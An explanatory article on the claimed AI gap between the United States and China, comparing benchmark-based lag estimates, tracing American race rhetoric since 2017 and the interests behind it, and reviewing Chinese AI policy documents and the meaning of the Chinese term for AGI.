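# The "AI gap" with China: the evidence for it, and what talk of an AI race has done to policy

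## What a claim of an AI gap says

An AI gap is a claimed difference between the United States and China in artificial intelligence (AI) that is large enough to matter for policy. Either country can be behind. American officials, company leaders and commentators have talked about such a gap since 2017, usually while describing the two countries as rivals in a race. The term echoes the "missile gap" that American politicians saw with the Soviet Union during the Cold War.

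Two claims from the spring of 2026 appear to contradict each other. In April, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), stated that the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed". On 1 May, CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, published an evaluation that put DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had examined, about eight months behind the leading American models.

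Both claims compare the best models of each country, but they use different tests and different units. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) gives the difference between the models' scores on one date in Arena, a ranking based on people's votes for which model gave the better answer. CAISI ran the models through a set of benchmarks (standard collections of tasks), some of them unpublished, and worked out the lag in months between a US model reaching a level of capability and the first Chinese model reaching it.

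How many points a lag of some months amounts to depends on how fast the leaders improve. Suppose the best American score on a test climbs by five points a month. A country eight months behind then trails by forty points. If the score climbs by only half a point a month, perhaps because the test has become too easy to separate strong models, the same lag is four points, and someone who sees only the scores will think the two countries are nearly level. So a small difference in scores and a long lag can both be true. They need not be, since voters on a website and the designers of a cybersecurity test reward different things, and a model may do well with one and badly with the other.

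Both kinds of figure were still in use in the autumn. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the difference at around 3 percent. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote of Chinese models falling up to nine months behind.

### Who the claims are about

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) lists three American companies competing for the lead in models: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google. Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and xAI also build models. The contenders in China cannot be narrowed to so few. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai out of Tsinghua University. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up,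 surprised Silicon Valley in July 2026 with its Kimi K3 model. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei all maintain model families, and in June 2026 even the food-delivery company Meituan released a model trained entirely on Chinese chips.

The White House sets the direction of American AI policy. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on voluntary safety standards, and Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues the country's national AI plans.

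CAISI, whose estimates of the lag appear in many arguments, works for one of the two countries being compared. The White House's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models and assess the state of international competition, and NIST describes it as a key part of its own work to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". But CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, which makes it harder to pick tests that favour one side. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, and its published results put its model much closer to the American ones.

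### What the gap is a gap in

Most claims of an AI gap concern the best models. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date, so the frontier moves whenever a developer produces something better. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, uses "frontier AI" in roughly this sense, but *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists several competing definitions and finds no agreement among them. Some lawmakers prefer a fixed threshold. California's Senate Bill 53, mentioned in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), sets it at 10^26 arithmetic operations in training. The choice of definition affects comparisons between countries, because a Chinese laboratory that got excellent results with modest computing power could be at the frontier in the relative sense but below California's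 threshold.

Which model is best also depends on the task. Gul ranks Seedance, a video generator made by TikTok's owner, ByteDance, among the most capable systems of its kind. Gul thinks that no single Chinese company may ever outperform the top American ones on every measure, but that different firms may lead in different areas. If so, a lag figure is incomplete, because it compares only the leading model from each country and leaves out how many other developers are close behind.

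Many strong Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the trained parameters (the numbers that determine how the model responds) and anyone can download, run and change the model. The leading American companies mostly keep theirs closed and sell access. An open-weight model can trail the frontier and still win users. In *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), a Brookings podcast discussion, the former White House official R. David Edelman said companies had told him privately that they were uncomfortable running Chinese models but would do so anyway for work that did not need the very best model, because the cost was about 5% of that of an American one.

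A developer's closeness to the frontier is also an uncertain guide to how well it could do on its own. A follower can cheaply acquire part of a leader's ability through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A follower that relies on distillation might stay close for years without being able to overtake the leader.

Other claims concern the resources needed to make models. One is compute, the processing power of the chips that train and run AI models. US export controls target it by restricting sales of chips, chipmaking machines and related technology to China. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at Brookings, argued in the same discussion that the controls are slowing Chinese laboratories in the near term but have also given Beijing a powerful reason to build a complete chip industry of its own. The gap in compute today may therefore be a poor guide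 to the gap ten years from now. Chips also need electricity, and Edelman thought that China had more spare grid capacity than the United States and more new power on the way.

Money and people are hard to compare. Stanford HAI puts American private investment in AI far above Chinese, but warns that private figures probably understate China's total because the Chinese state also invests through its own funds. People can be compared by counting researchers, the papers they publish, or the countries they move to, and the results differ. Stanford HAI has China ahead in number of publications and in citations, and the United States ahead in top-tier models and higher-impact patents. It also reports a steep fall in the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States. The country's ability to attract foreign talent was Edelman's first reason for betting on American innovation.

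Adoption is how widely firms, government and armed forces use AI, as distinct from how good the best model is. The common view that America leads is least certain on this measure. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, pointed out in autumn 2025 that Chinese factories had installed more industrial robots in the previous year than the rest of the world combined. Chan expects software innovation to go faster in the United States, but expects innovation in what he calls physical AI, such as robots and self-driving vehicles, to go faster in China, where manufacturers can supply the parts and put the machines to work. Edelman also emphasizes adoption, arguing that a model with a perfect score on every benchmark does little for a country if it isn't used outside the laboratory.

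Military use is the part of adoption that outsiders know least about, since armed forces have good reason to hide what works and what does not. It is also the part where it is least clear what being ahead means, because an army that adopted AI faster than its rival would be ahead by a simple count but might be worse off. Edelman worried that countries would field error-prone systems too early, and that a downed aircraft or a rogue air-defence battery might then start a war that neither side wanted.

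### Three separate questions

For each of these things, one can ask who is ahead and by how much. The evidence on who has the best model comes from testing models, and the evidence on most of the other things comes from counting chips, money, people and users. These are difficult but ordinary measurement problems, so better measurement should reduce disagreement.

The value of a lead depends on what the leader can do before the other side catches up. Much of the American discussion turns on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most or all of the intellectual work that people do. Definitions vary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines AGI as matching or surpassing humans on all or nearly all cognitive tasks, while Froman's definition also requires the system to improve itself. Some people expect the first country with AGI to gain a decisive strategic advantage,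 a lead large enough to give it lasting dominance over all rivals. On that assumption, an eight-month lead could be worth almost any sacrifice. If AGI arrives gradually and the rival has it half a year later, the same eight months might bring some early profits and a good deal of prestige. Edelman doubted that anyone would notice the moment AGI arrived, and thought one could argue that some form of it already exists.

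In *China, the United States, and the AI Race*, Froman accepted that the United States led in AI models but doubted how much the lead mattered. He judged that the country was "doing quite well" if success means building the biggest and best model, and he took comfort from a NIST report in which the best American model beat the best Chinese one on almost every benchmark. He quoted an estimate by David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, that China was three to six months behind, though he added that nobody could be certain. He then asked what would happen in those months to put the winner in a categorically different position, and whether China was even running on the same course. Further benchmark results would not answer these questions, since he already accepted that American models were ahead. He left the questions open, but he wanted Americans to be less confident that their lead in models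 mattered.

Others think a short lead matters in at least some areas. Chan, who rejects the idea of a single race, still wants the United States to keep its advantage in cyber capabilities. He gave the example of Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws. If China had a model of that level first, he argued, it could test American defences before the defenders had anything comparable. The value of a lead may therefore have to be judged separately for each use, since six months could be trivial for office software but serious for hacking.

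The evidence on this question is mostly indirect. Historical cases show what earlier technological leads brought to the countries that held them, but none of those technologies was AGI. Formal models, which work out mathematically how rivals would behave under stated assumptions, make the reasoning exact but cannot show that the assumptions hold. Chinese policy documents and speeches help assess Froman's doubt about the course, because a lead towards AGI is less of a victory if China is aiming at something else. Chan summarized the Chinese as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that they take the technology very seriously and mainly want it in factories, hospitals and government offices.

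The remaining question is what effect it has to describe AI development in the two countries as a contest that one of them will win. This race framing is broader than the idea of an arms race, in which each state builds up military power because the other does, although speakers often confuse the two. The framing might spur useful investment and keep a government alert to a real rival. It might also feed a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make the other feel threatened, so that both arm. Surveys and experiments can show how people respond when someone describes AI to them as a race, and case studies of spending, trade rules and regulation can show what governments did while using such language. Neither easily shows what those governments would have done without it. Edelman raised this difficulty about China's drive for its own chips. American restrictions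 may have strengthened the economic nationalists in Beijing, or Beijing may have been heading that way regardless, and he thought we may never know which.

A person's view of who leads in AI does not determine their view of whether "race" is the right way to describe the competition. Edelman expects the United States to stay at the frontier, but he also thinks American officials mostly use talk of a race to justify policies after the fact. He thinks the idea of a race has deeper roots in Chinese policy. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, observed that the Trump administration often invokes the race to explain its push for more energy production and lighter regulation of AI companies.

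Public statements are better evidence of how people use the idea of a gap than of how large the gap is. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum has said that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". He could say this, and make the same case for new power plants, whether the country was a year ahead or a year behind.

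## What American officials, companies and commentators have said since 2017

American talk of an AI race with China began as a reaction to a July 2017 plan in which China's State Council aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. That November Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, described the plan at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He said the Chinese "will have caught up" by 2020, would be better than the Americans by 2025, and would dominate the AI industry by 2030.

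In *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), Schmidt listed China's AI targets and told the audience that they were China's. Asked how likely the United States was to remain dominant in five years' time, he himself assumed that it would keep its lead for that long and that China would then "possibly" be level. He found it hard to see how China could have overtaken by then. Defense One's headline, *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017), presented the 2025 target as his own forecast. AI Now Institute's *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race*, a timeline by a research group critical of large technology companies, also quotes Schmidt without his remark that the targets came from the Chinese government.

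Schmidt wanted China's plan to have the effect of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite whose launch led to the creation of NASA. He asked for a national strategy, more money for basic research and easier immigration for foreign computer scientists, and he did not care whether fear or a wish to lead motivated the country. But he disliked the term "arms race", partly because he thought defining AI as a weapon was limiting or even wrong. Alarm was not yet widespread, and CNAS's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017), a commentary from the following month, complained that some people in the military and Silicon Valley had scoffed at the Chinese plan.

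Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, raised competition from China at a Senate hearing about privacy on 10 April 2018. He was there because Cambridge Analytica, a research firm that had worked with Trump's campaign, had harvested data from 87 million Facebook users. Senator Orrin Hatch asked what changes in the law might prevent a repeat. Zuckerberg accepted that companies should obtain special consent for sensitive features such as face recognition, but he wanted them to remain free to innovate there, "or else we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors", as Quartz's *Zuckerberg’s talking points* quotes him. In *Senator Sullivan* (2018), a transcript from the Office of Senator Dan Sullivan, Zuckerberg calls Chinese companies "a real strategic and competitive threat". A press photographer also captured his notes for the day, which show that he was prepared to reply to any proposal to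 break up Facebook by saying that a break-up would strengthen Chinese companies.

In the same year Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), and Schmidt became its chair. The commission delivered its final report in 2021. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work told Americans their country was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They described a much closer race than Schmidt had in 2017, calling China an AI peer in many areas and a leader in some applications, but they did not say it was ahead overall. They asked for $40 billion in federal money for AI research and perhaps $35 billion for chip factories, and they expected the government to spend hundreds of billions in the coming years.

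### Chips and AGI

The Biden administration turned the worry into a doctrine about how far ahead of China the United States should stay. In a September 2022 speech, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) named three families of technology that would matter most in the coming decade, one of which was computing, including chips and AI. A month later the administration imposed broad export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) describes the "Sullivan doctrine" as staying several generations ahead. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview from late 2025, both speakers recall a different formula, "as large a lead as possible". The difference matters because a country could stop once it was several generations ahead, but the second formula sets no point at which to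 stop.

Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, belonged to the small group that designed the controls. He says he became convinced between 2018 and 2020 that chips were the place to apply pressure, because computing power seemed to determine how good a model could be. In those years researchers established scaling laws, which describe how AI models improve as developers train them with more computing power.

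Accounts differ on how much AGI influenced the chip controls. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history from 2026, attributes the policy partly to a belief that AGI would bring a decisive strategic advantage. Buchanan insists that the controls "don't need AGI assumptions", and recalls that officials justified them by pointing to the use of such chips in work on nuclear weapons and codes. He has an interest in presenting the policy as sound whatever happens with AGI. But even by Transformer's account, officials were most concerned about AGI after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when the first controls were already in force. AGI therefore more likely raised the stakes of an existing policy than prompted it.

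By the end of Biden's term, the concern was explicit. In *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming*, a March 2025 interview with Ezra Klein of the New York Times, Buchanan said that he and his colleagues had been building a foundation for something that would arrive after they left office. Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* reports that he expected transformative AI before the end of the decade.

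The best-known public statements of this view are two essays from 2024. In "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the Chinese Communist Party would eventually recognise the importance of AGI and that the survival of the free world was at stake. He called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power plants. In "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed an "entente strategy", an idea he credited to a draft from the think tank RAND. A group of allied democracies would build powerful AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals. The group would then offer other countries a share of the economic benefits in return for becoming liberal democracies, and those that refused would face a militarily superior alliance. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both assumed that AI could bring something like a decisive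 strategic advantage, and their proposals make little sense without that assumption.

### January 2025

Most of the themes came up within about ten days in January 2025. On the 13th a reporter asked Jake Sullivan to name the greatest threat to national security. The Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025) reports that he passed over China and Russia as easy answers and chose the speed of change in AI. A few days later he called Axios to warn of catastrophe. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), the next few years would determine both whether AI led to disaster and whether China or America won the "AI arms race". Sullivan was worried about both losing to China and the technology itself, and those concerns do not always support the same policy.

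On 20 January 2025, Trump took office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and DeepSeek released its R1 model. The next day Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which sells AI services to the Pentagon and other customers, ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". The advertisement linked to a letter with a five-point plan.

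R1 had the larger effect on estimates of the gap. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, recalls that some experts put the United States three years or more ahead in late 2022, when the first chip controls and ChatGPT appeared. He names R1 as the most notable of the releases that cut that lead to months. R1 also prompted new calls for deregulation. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said it showed that the race was "very competitive" and that Trump had been right to rescind Biden's order, which he said had "hamstrung American AI companies".

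The first half of that statement was a fair reading of R1, but the second half does not follow from it. A strong Chinese model shows that a Chinese company is close. To show that Biden's order had held American companies back, one would need evidence of what they would have built without it. R1 also can't have been much of a reason for revoking the order, since it was released the same day.

In its 2025 submission to the White House for the AI Action Plan, OpenAI used the race with China to argue for nearly everything it wanted. By Transformer's count, the document mentions China more than thirty times, including in every policy proposal. The company asked for faster construction of data centres, more use of AI in government and looser copyright rules on training data. The argument for looser copyright rules is at least direct, if Chinese developers really do train on whatever they like.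 But the public would want some of the other proposals, such as better software in government offices, even if China had no AI industry.

### The estimates of 2026

At a congressional hearing in June 2026, members of both parties supported keeping America's lead in AI (Quaggin, 2026, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*). Two weeks later Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Jim Banks said they worried that China was eroding that lead. The speakers covered in *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race* (Quaggin, 2026) cast America as a superhero and China as a supervillain.

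Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in mid-July. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it below only the two newest American models. Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI". He wrote that Chinese models had commonly been thought to be six to eight months behind, and that the gap had now closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks". This estimate, too, changed as it was repeated. Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, an article in the South China Morning Post, leaves out "something approaching" in its first sentence. The line under the headline says K3 is narrowing the gap *within* weeks, which describes how fast the gap is narrowing rather than how large it is.

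Fedasiuk was less certain than his title suggests. "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on," he told Chow a few days later. Chow found Washington stuck on how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict open-weight Chinese models in the United States, and how to get other countries to use American AI.

By October, estimates of the American lead had lengthened again. At a Harvard forum, Jake Sullivan put it at around six months and credited it largely to chips. He said China makes only about four percent as many chips as Nvidia, but that smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres raise its effective share to nearly forty percent (*Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development*, The Harvard Crimson, 2026). Ylli Bajraktari, who had led the NSCAI's staff, agreed that America was ahead but called the race increasingly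 "neck and neck".

| Date | Speaker | Estimate of the American lead |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Schmidt | Would last about five more years |
| Late 2022 | Experts cited by Chow | Three years or more |
| Autumn 2025 | David Sacks, as quoted by Froman | Three to six months |
| July 2026 | Fedasiuk, as quoted by Shen | Approaching "a matter of weeks" |
| October 2026 | Jake Sullivan, in The Harvard Crimson | About six months |
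| November 2026 | Ahmed | Up to nine months |

These figures are not directly comparable. Schmidt predicted how long a lead would last, while the later speakers estimated how large it was. They may also have used different tests, and a new model from either side can change the estimate overnight. China may have nearly caught up in July and then fallen back, but the last three rows do not prove it.

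### Four positions

The speakers disagree less about who is ahead than about what to do. Some, including the investor Marc Andreessen and David Sacks in his comment on R1, want speed above all. In an essay against AI safety regulation, Andreessen called Chinese global dominance the single greatest risk of AI. The argument is that a country that restrains its companies while its rival does not will lose, and that losing would be worse than any harm the restraint might have prevented. This holds only if the rules would noticeably slow American companies and Chinese companies face nothing comparable. Jake Sullivan disputes the first condition, since he thinks a concrete plan with guardrails could eventually speed up innovation. The AI Now Institute disputes the second, pointing to China's growing body of data protection law and its antitrust action against Alibaba and Tencent.

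Sullivan, Buchanan and Amodei want to protect the lead with export controls. Buchanan, who helped develop the case for controls, claims only that the lead "buys us time", and he says the government gets no credit for time it does not use. He gives the example of the tank, which the British and French invented during the First World War and the Germans used to much greater effect at the start of the Second. He fears that America will invent the best AI but another country will learn first how to fight with it. By his reasoning, the case for controls is incomplete without a plan for using the time.

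A third group wants America to win through the adoption of its technology. For David Sacks, winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack", from chips to software. On this view, it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for export controls to push China to make its own. Nvidia, which sells the chips, has called the controls misguided. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction, though he did so before the strongest models of 2026 were released. His view of AGI fits with Sacks's view of chips. Selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American suppliers and carries little risk unless AGI is near, in which case the sales might help China reach it.

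In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, Sebastian Mallaby, like Edelman, suggests that adoption at home may matter more than having the smartest model. Buchanan sees three separate competitions, over the best models, the world market, and military and intelligence use, and wants the United States to win all of them. The second and third positions therefore conflict mainly over selling chips to China.

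The last group rejects the race framing. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America (not to be confused with David Sacks), asks whose agendas the rivalry serves. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who has studied the narrative with Transformer's reporter, calls the idea of a race to decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could bring about the contest it describes. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment warns that the race framing leaves American policymakers with an increasingly unrealistic picture of what China wants. Samm Sacks also reports that, at a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, a Chinese participant said the first line of the American AI Action Plan, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The account is secondhand, but it is the kind of evidence this group needs to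 support its position, because it concerns the effect of race language.

These critics differ in how much of the race idea they reject. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says that Chinese developers are racing, but for efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. One can accept this and still think, as Kyle Chan does, that the United States should stay ahead in some fields. The strongest objection to rejecting the race idea outright is that a rival could become dangerous with the AI it has, even if it isn't pursuing AGI.

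People fit these groups only loosely. Jake Sullivan, for example, defends the chip controls, and in 2025 he warned of an arms race. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) argued that neither country could safely race ahead without talking to the other about the dangers. By October he was saying that perhaps the most important race was to avoid a race to the bottom on safety.

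### What studies of the texts have found

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied all six "Oversight of AI" hearings that the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held in 2023 and 2024. Covering the full set makes it harder to pick only quotations that make everyone in Washington sound obsessed with China. The hearings contain about fifteen hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach first classified the witnesses by the interest they represented, then marked passages, usually of about three lines, and grouped them into themes, while keeping notes on what shared understandings of AI came up.

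Speakers returned to three themes: that AI is enormously beneficial, that it is inevitable, and that it is bound up with American values and interests. Leach calls the third "AI nationalism". William Dally of Nvidia told senators to balance security concerns against "preserving the U.S. lead in this technology area". Rijul Gupta, head of a company that detects deepfakes, warned them against China's state-driven model of regulation. Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party, and wanted to know how to promote AI that strengthened open societies.

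These examples show that AI nationalism is a wider idea than the race framing. Dally was talking about a lead, but Gupta and Coons were talking about political systems and could have said the same if China had been ten years behind.

Leach concludes that industry witnesses supplied these ideas and senators took them up. Both groups did voice them in the hearings, but it is harder to establish that senators got them from the witnesses, because senators had been hearing about competition with China from generals, think tanks and each other since 2017. Leach also describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but the study's appendix puts only eight of the 21 in that category alone. Others were academics, people from the news business or former employees of AI companies. The study also coded the hearings for industry-dominated framings and produced representative quotations,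 not frequencies. It can therefore establish that AI nationalism was present in the hearings, but not how much of the talk it made up or whether it grew.

The AI Now Institute compiled a timeline running from Schmidt's 2017 speech to September 2023, and concluded that race talk had gone from a sporadic talking point to an institutionalized position. The history of the NSCAI supports this. When it closed in 2021, Schmidt and Bajraktari carried on its work in a privately funded organization, the Special Competitive Studies Project. But the institute selected the timeline's entries to show how companies used the "arms race" against regulation, so the growing number of entries is weak evidence of a trend. The timeline also gets some dates wrong, such as placing Zuckerberg's April testimony in August.

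### The same policy from any gap

People's advice often stays the same when the gap changes, which suggests that the size of the gap isn't what moves them. In 2018 Zuckerberg wanted lighter rules so that American companies would not fall behind. In 2024 a website funded by Andreessen's firm warned that a California safety bill would "let China take the lead", which assumes that China did not already have it. In January 2025 David Sacks also argued for lighter rules, though he called the race very competitive. People argued against regulation both when they thought the lead was comfortable, because regulation might squander it, and when they thought it was narrow, because America could not afford to lose any ground.

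Supporters of export controls can similarly cite a long lead as evidence that the controls work, and a short one as evidence that the country needs them more than ever. In 2022, when some experts thought the lead was already three years, they wanted it to be as large as possible. Buchanan said in late 2025 that he would have liked to do more, and faster. In October 2026, when Jake Sullivan estimated that the lead was down to about six months, he credited what remained of it to chips. Supporters can cite Sullivan's forty percent as a reason for better enforcement, while opponents can cite it as evidence that the controls leak so badly that they may not be worth their cost.

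Schmidt called for public investment when he thought China was five years from catching up, and for far more when he thought it was a peer. Critics of the race framing base their case on what China wants and on the effects of the rhetoric. Neither depends on how Kimi K3 ranks, so their arguments are no more sensitive to the gap than anyone else's.

The advice may still be right, because a policy can be sensible across a wide range of gaps. Buchanan says openly that he thinks the chip controls are such a policy. He also says the counterargument that would have troubled him most is that the US government might not be able to enforce them, a claim that can be investigated. But the pattern does undermine the use of a particular gap as the decisive reason for a policy. If a speaker would recommend the same thing whether the gap was three years, six months or three weeks, new test results are unlikely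 to settle the argument.

### Whether it matters who profits

Samm Sacks told Transformer, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," and called this an open secret in Washington. Many of the people who invoke China stand to gain from it. Fortune (2020) noted that Schmidt, while appearing to stoke fears of Chinese dominance, had invested in AI start-ups and had a huge holding in Alphabet. Wang's company won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and in 2023 he told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Shortly after publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. In September 2021 twelve former security officials warned that antitrust laws would hand technological leadership to China. According to a Politico investigation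 cited by the AI Now Institute, all twelve had ties to organizations funded by or linked to big technology companies.

A claim can be true even if the speaker stands to gain from it. Speakers' interests also differ. Nvidia would earn more if it could sell freely to China, and it says America wins by sharing its technology. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, and its head wants to keep chips from them. Each firm presents its preferred policy as the way to win, so knowing that a speaker has a stake does not tell us which of two opposite claims to disbelieve. Transformer discloses that its main funder, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded research groups whose people and ideas shaped the chip controls it criticizes.

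Zuckerberg's 2018 claim about Chinese strength in face recognition was sound, but the inference he drew about American privacy law was weak. Quartz pointed out that China had three billion-dollar companies specializing in face recognition and the United States had none. It attributed this largely to the Chinese government, which backed the companies and used their products for surveillance. A consent rule for Facebook users would have had little to do with that difference.

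If ten executives and former officials say that China is catching up, and all ten gain from the belief, their agreement adds little to what the first one said. Someone who can look at the underlying facts needs to check the claim. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

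## What Chinese policy documents and leaders say

The 2017 plan that alarmed Schmidt did present AI as a contest between countries. In DigiChina's full English translation, *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017), China's State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and set out to give China a first-mover advantage. The Council also acknowledged that China, though second in the world for published papers and patents, lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few top researchers.

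The plan contains targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030. Schmidt passed them on to his Washington audience in a stronger form.

| Year | The State Council's target | Size of core AI industry | Schmidt's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with advanced levels worldwide | Over 150 billion yuan | Will have caught up |
| 2025 | Some technologies and applications world-leading | Over 400 billion yuan | Better than the Americans |
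| 2030 | World-leading theories, technologies and applications; the world's primary AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion yuan | Will dominate the industry |

The two versions roughly agree only for 2020. A country can lead the world in some technologies without surpassing the United States overall, and its industry can be world-leading without dominating those of other countries. The Council did claim first place for China as the "primary" centre of innovation, but it compared China with "developed countries" and did not single out the United States.

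Wang Zhigang, then vice minister of science and technology, presented the plan as a step towards making China a global leader in science and technology as a whole, according to Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017). The State Council wanted AI to upgrade industry, care for an ageing population, help hospitals and courts, and strengthen national defence. It also wanted early warning of shifts in public mood, to keep society stable. The plan left the choice of technical routes mainly to companies, and none of its targets for 2030 describes AGI.

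### From leading in AI to using it

In the summer of 2025 the government issued guidance for the AI+ Initiative, a programme to bring AI into as many industries and public services as possible. Transformer calls it the country's most comprehensive blueprint for AI and says it does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The initiative is modelled on Internet+, a 2015 programme that did the same for the internet. Its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with demographic change. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's top economic planning body, has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Matt Sheehan told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what a technology can do for its goals "five years from now".

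This emphasis also suits China's strengths. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, points to its strong industry, plentiful data from particular sectors and large supply of mid-level talent. Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less capital than American ones, so it would make little sense for them to rely entirely on building ever larger models. If these constraints explain much of the emphasis, it could change once chips become plentiful.

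China's legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, on 12 March 2026. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of comments by specialists, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the 2021 plan. Most concern the use of AI. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* finds that Beijing is prioritizing practical applications across the economy over an exclusive focus on the frontier.

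The 15th Five-Year Plan mentions AGI in half a sentence, encouraging innovation in AI agents, robots and other technologies "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI", in Euclera's English translation. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. But Johanna Costigan, a writer who co-edited the DigiChina collection, notes that the government left AGI out of its 2026 work report, presented the same month. She infers that officials consider AGI worth researchers' time but expect it to take years, and want to exploit other forms of AI in the meantime.

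The online post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* concludes instead that the plan's drafters probably did not understand what AGI meant, because they gave what it considers the most important invention in history half a sentence in a 140-page document. But they may have understood the idea and doubted that it was near.

Two other items in the plan could matter for AGI: feasibility studies for ultra-large computing clusters and, under brain science, a "brain-inspired general intelligence system". MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) also reports a pledge of "extraordinary measures" to support China's bid for leadership in AI and other fields. Euclera translates the phrase as "unconventional measures", and the list that follows it covers chips, machine tools, basic software and advanced materials, but not AI models.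 The pledge is therefore better evidence that China wants to do without foreign suppliers than that it is pursuing AGI.

### The Chinese term for AGI

Chinese planners use the term 通用人工智能, *tongyong rengong zhineng*. *Tongyong* means "general-purpose" or "in general use", and *rengong zhineng* means "artificial intelligence". Costigan explains that "general" in the Chinese term refers to what people can use the tool for, while American definitions usually compare the system with a human mind. An official who promotes *tongyong* AI may simply want software that can be adapted to many industries.

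Some Chinese scholars apply the term to systems that already exist. Su and Jia (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, an article on the trap of comparing AI with nuclear technology, give large language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) as the leading example. This suggests that the term can mean more than a future machine equal to a person.

However, the broader meaning does not exclude the American one. *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, translates the phrase in the draft plan as "artificial general intelligence". The Chinese text alone does not show which meaning the drafters intended, and they may have liked a term that covers both.

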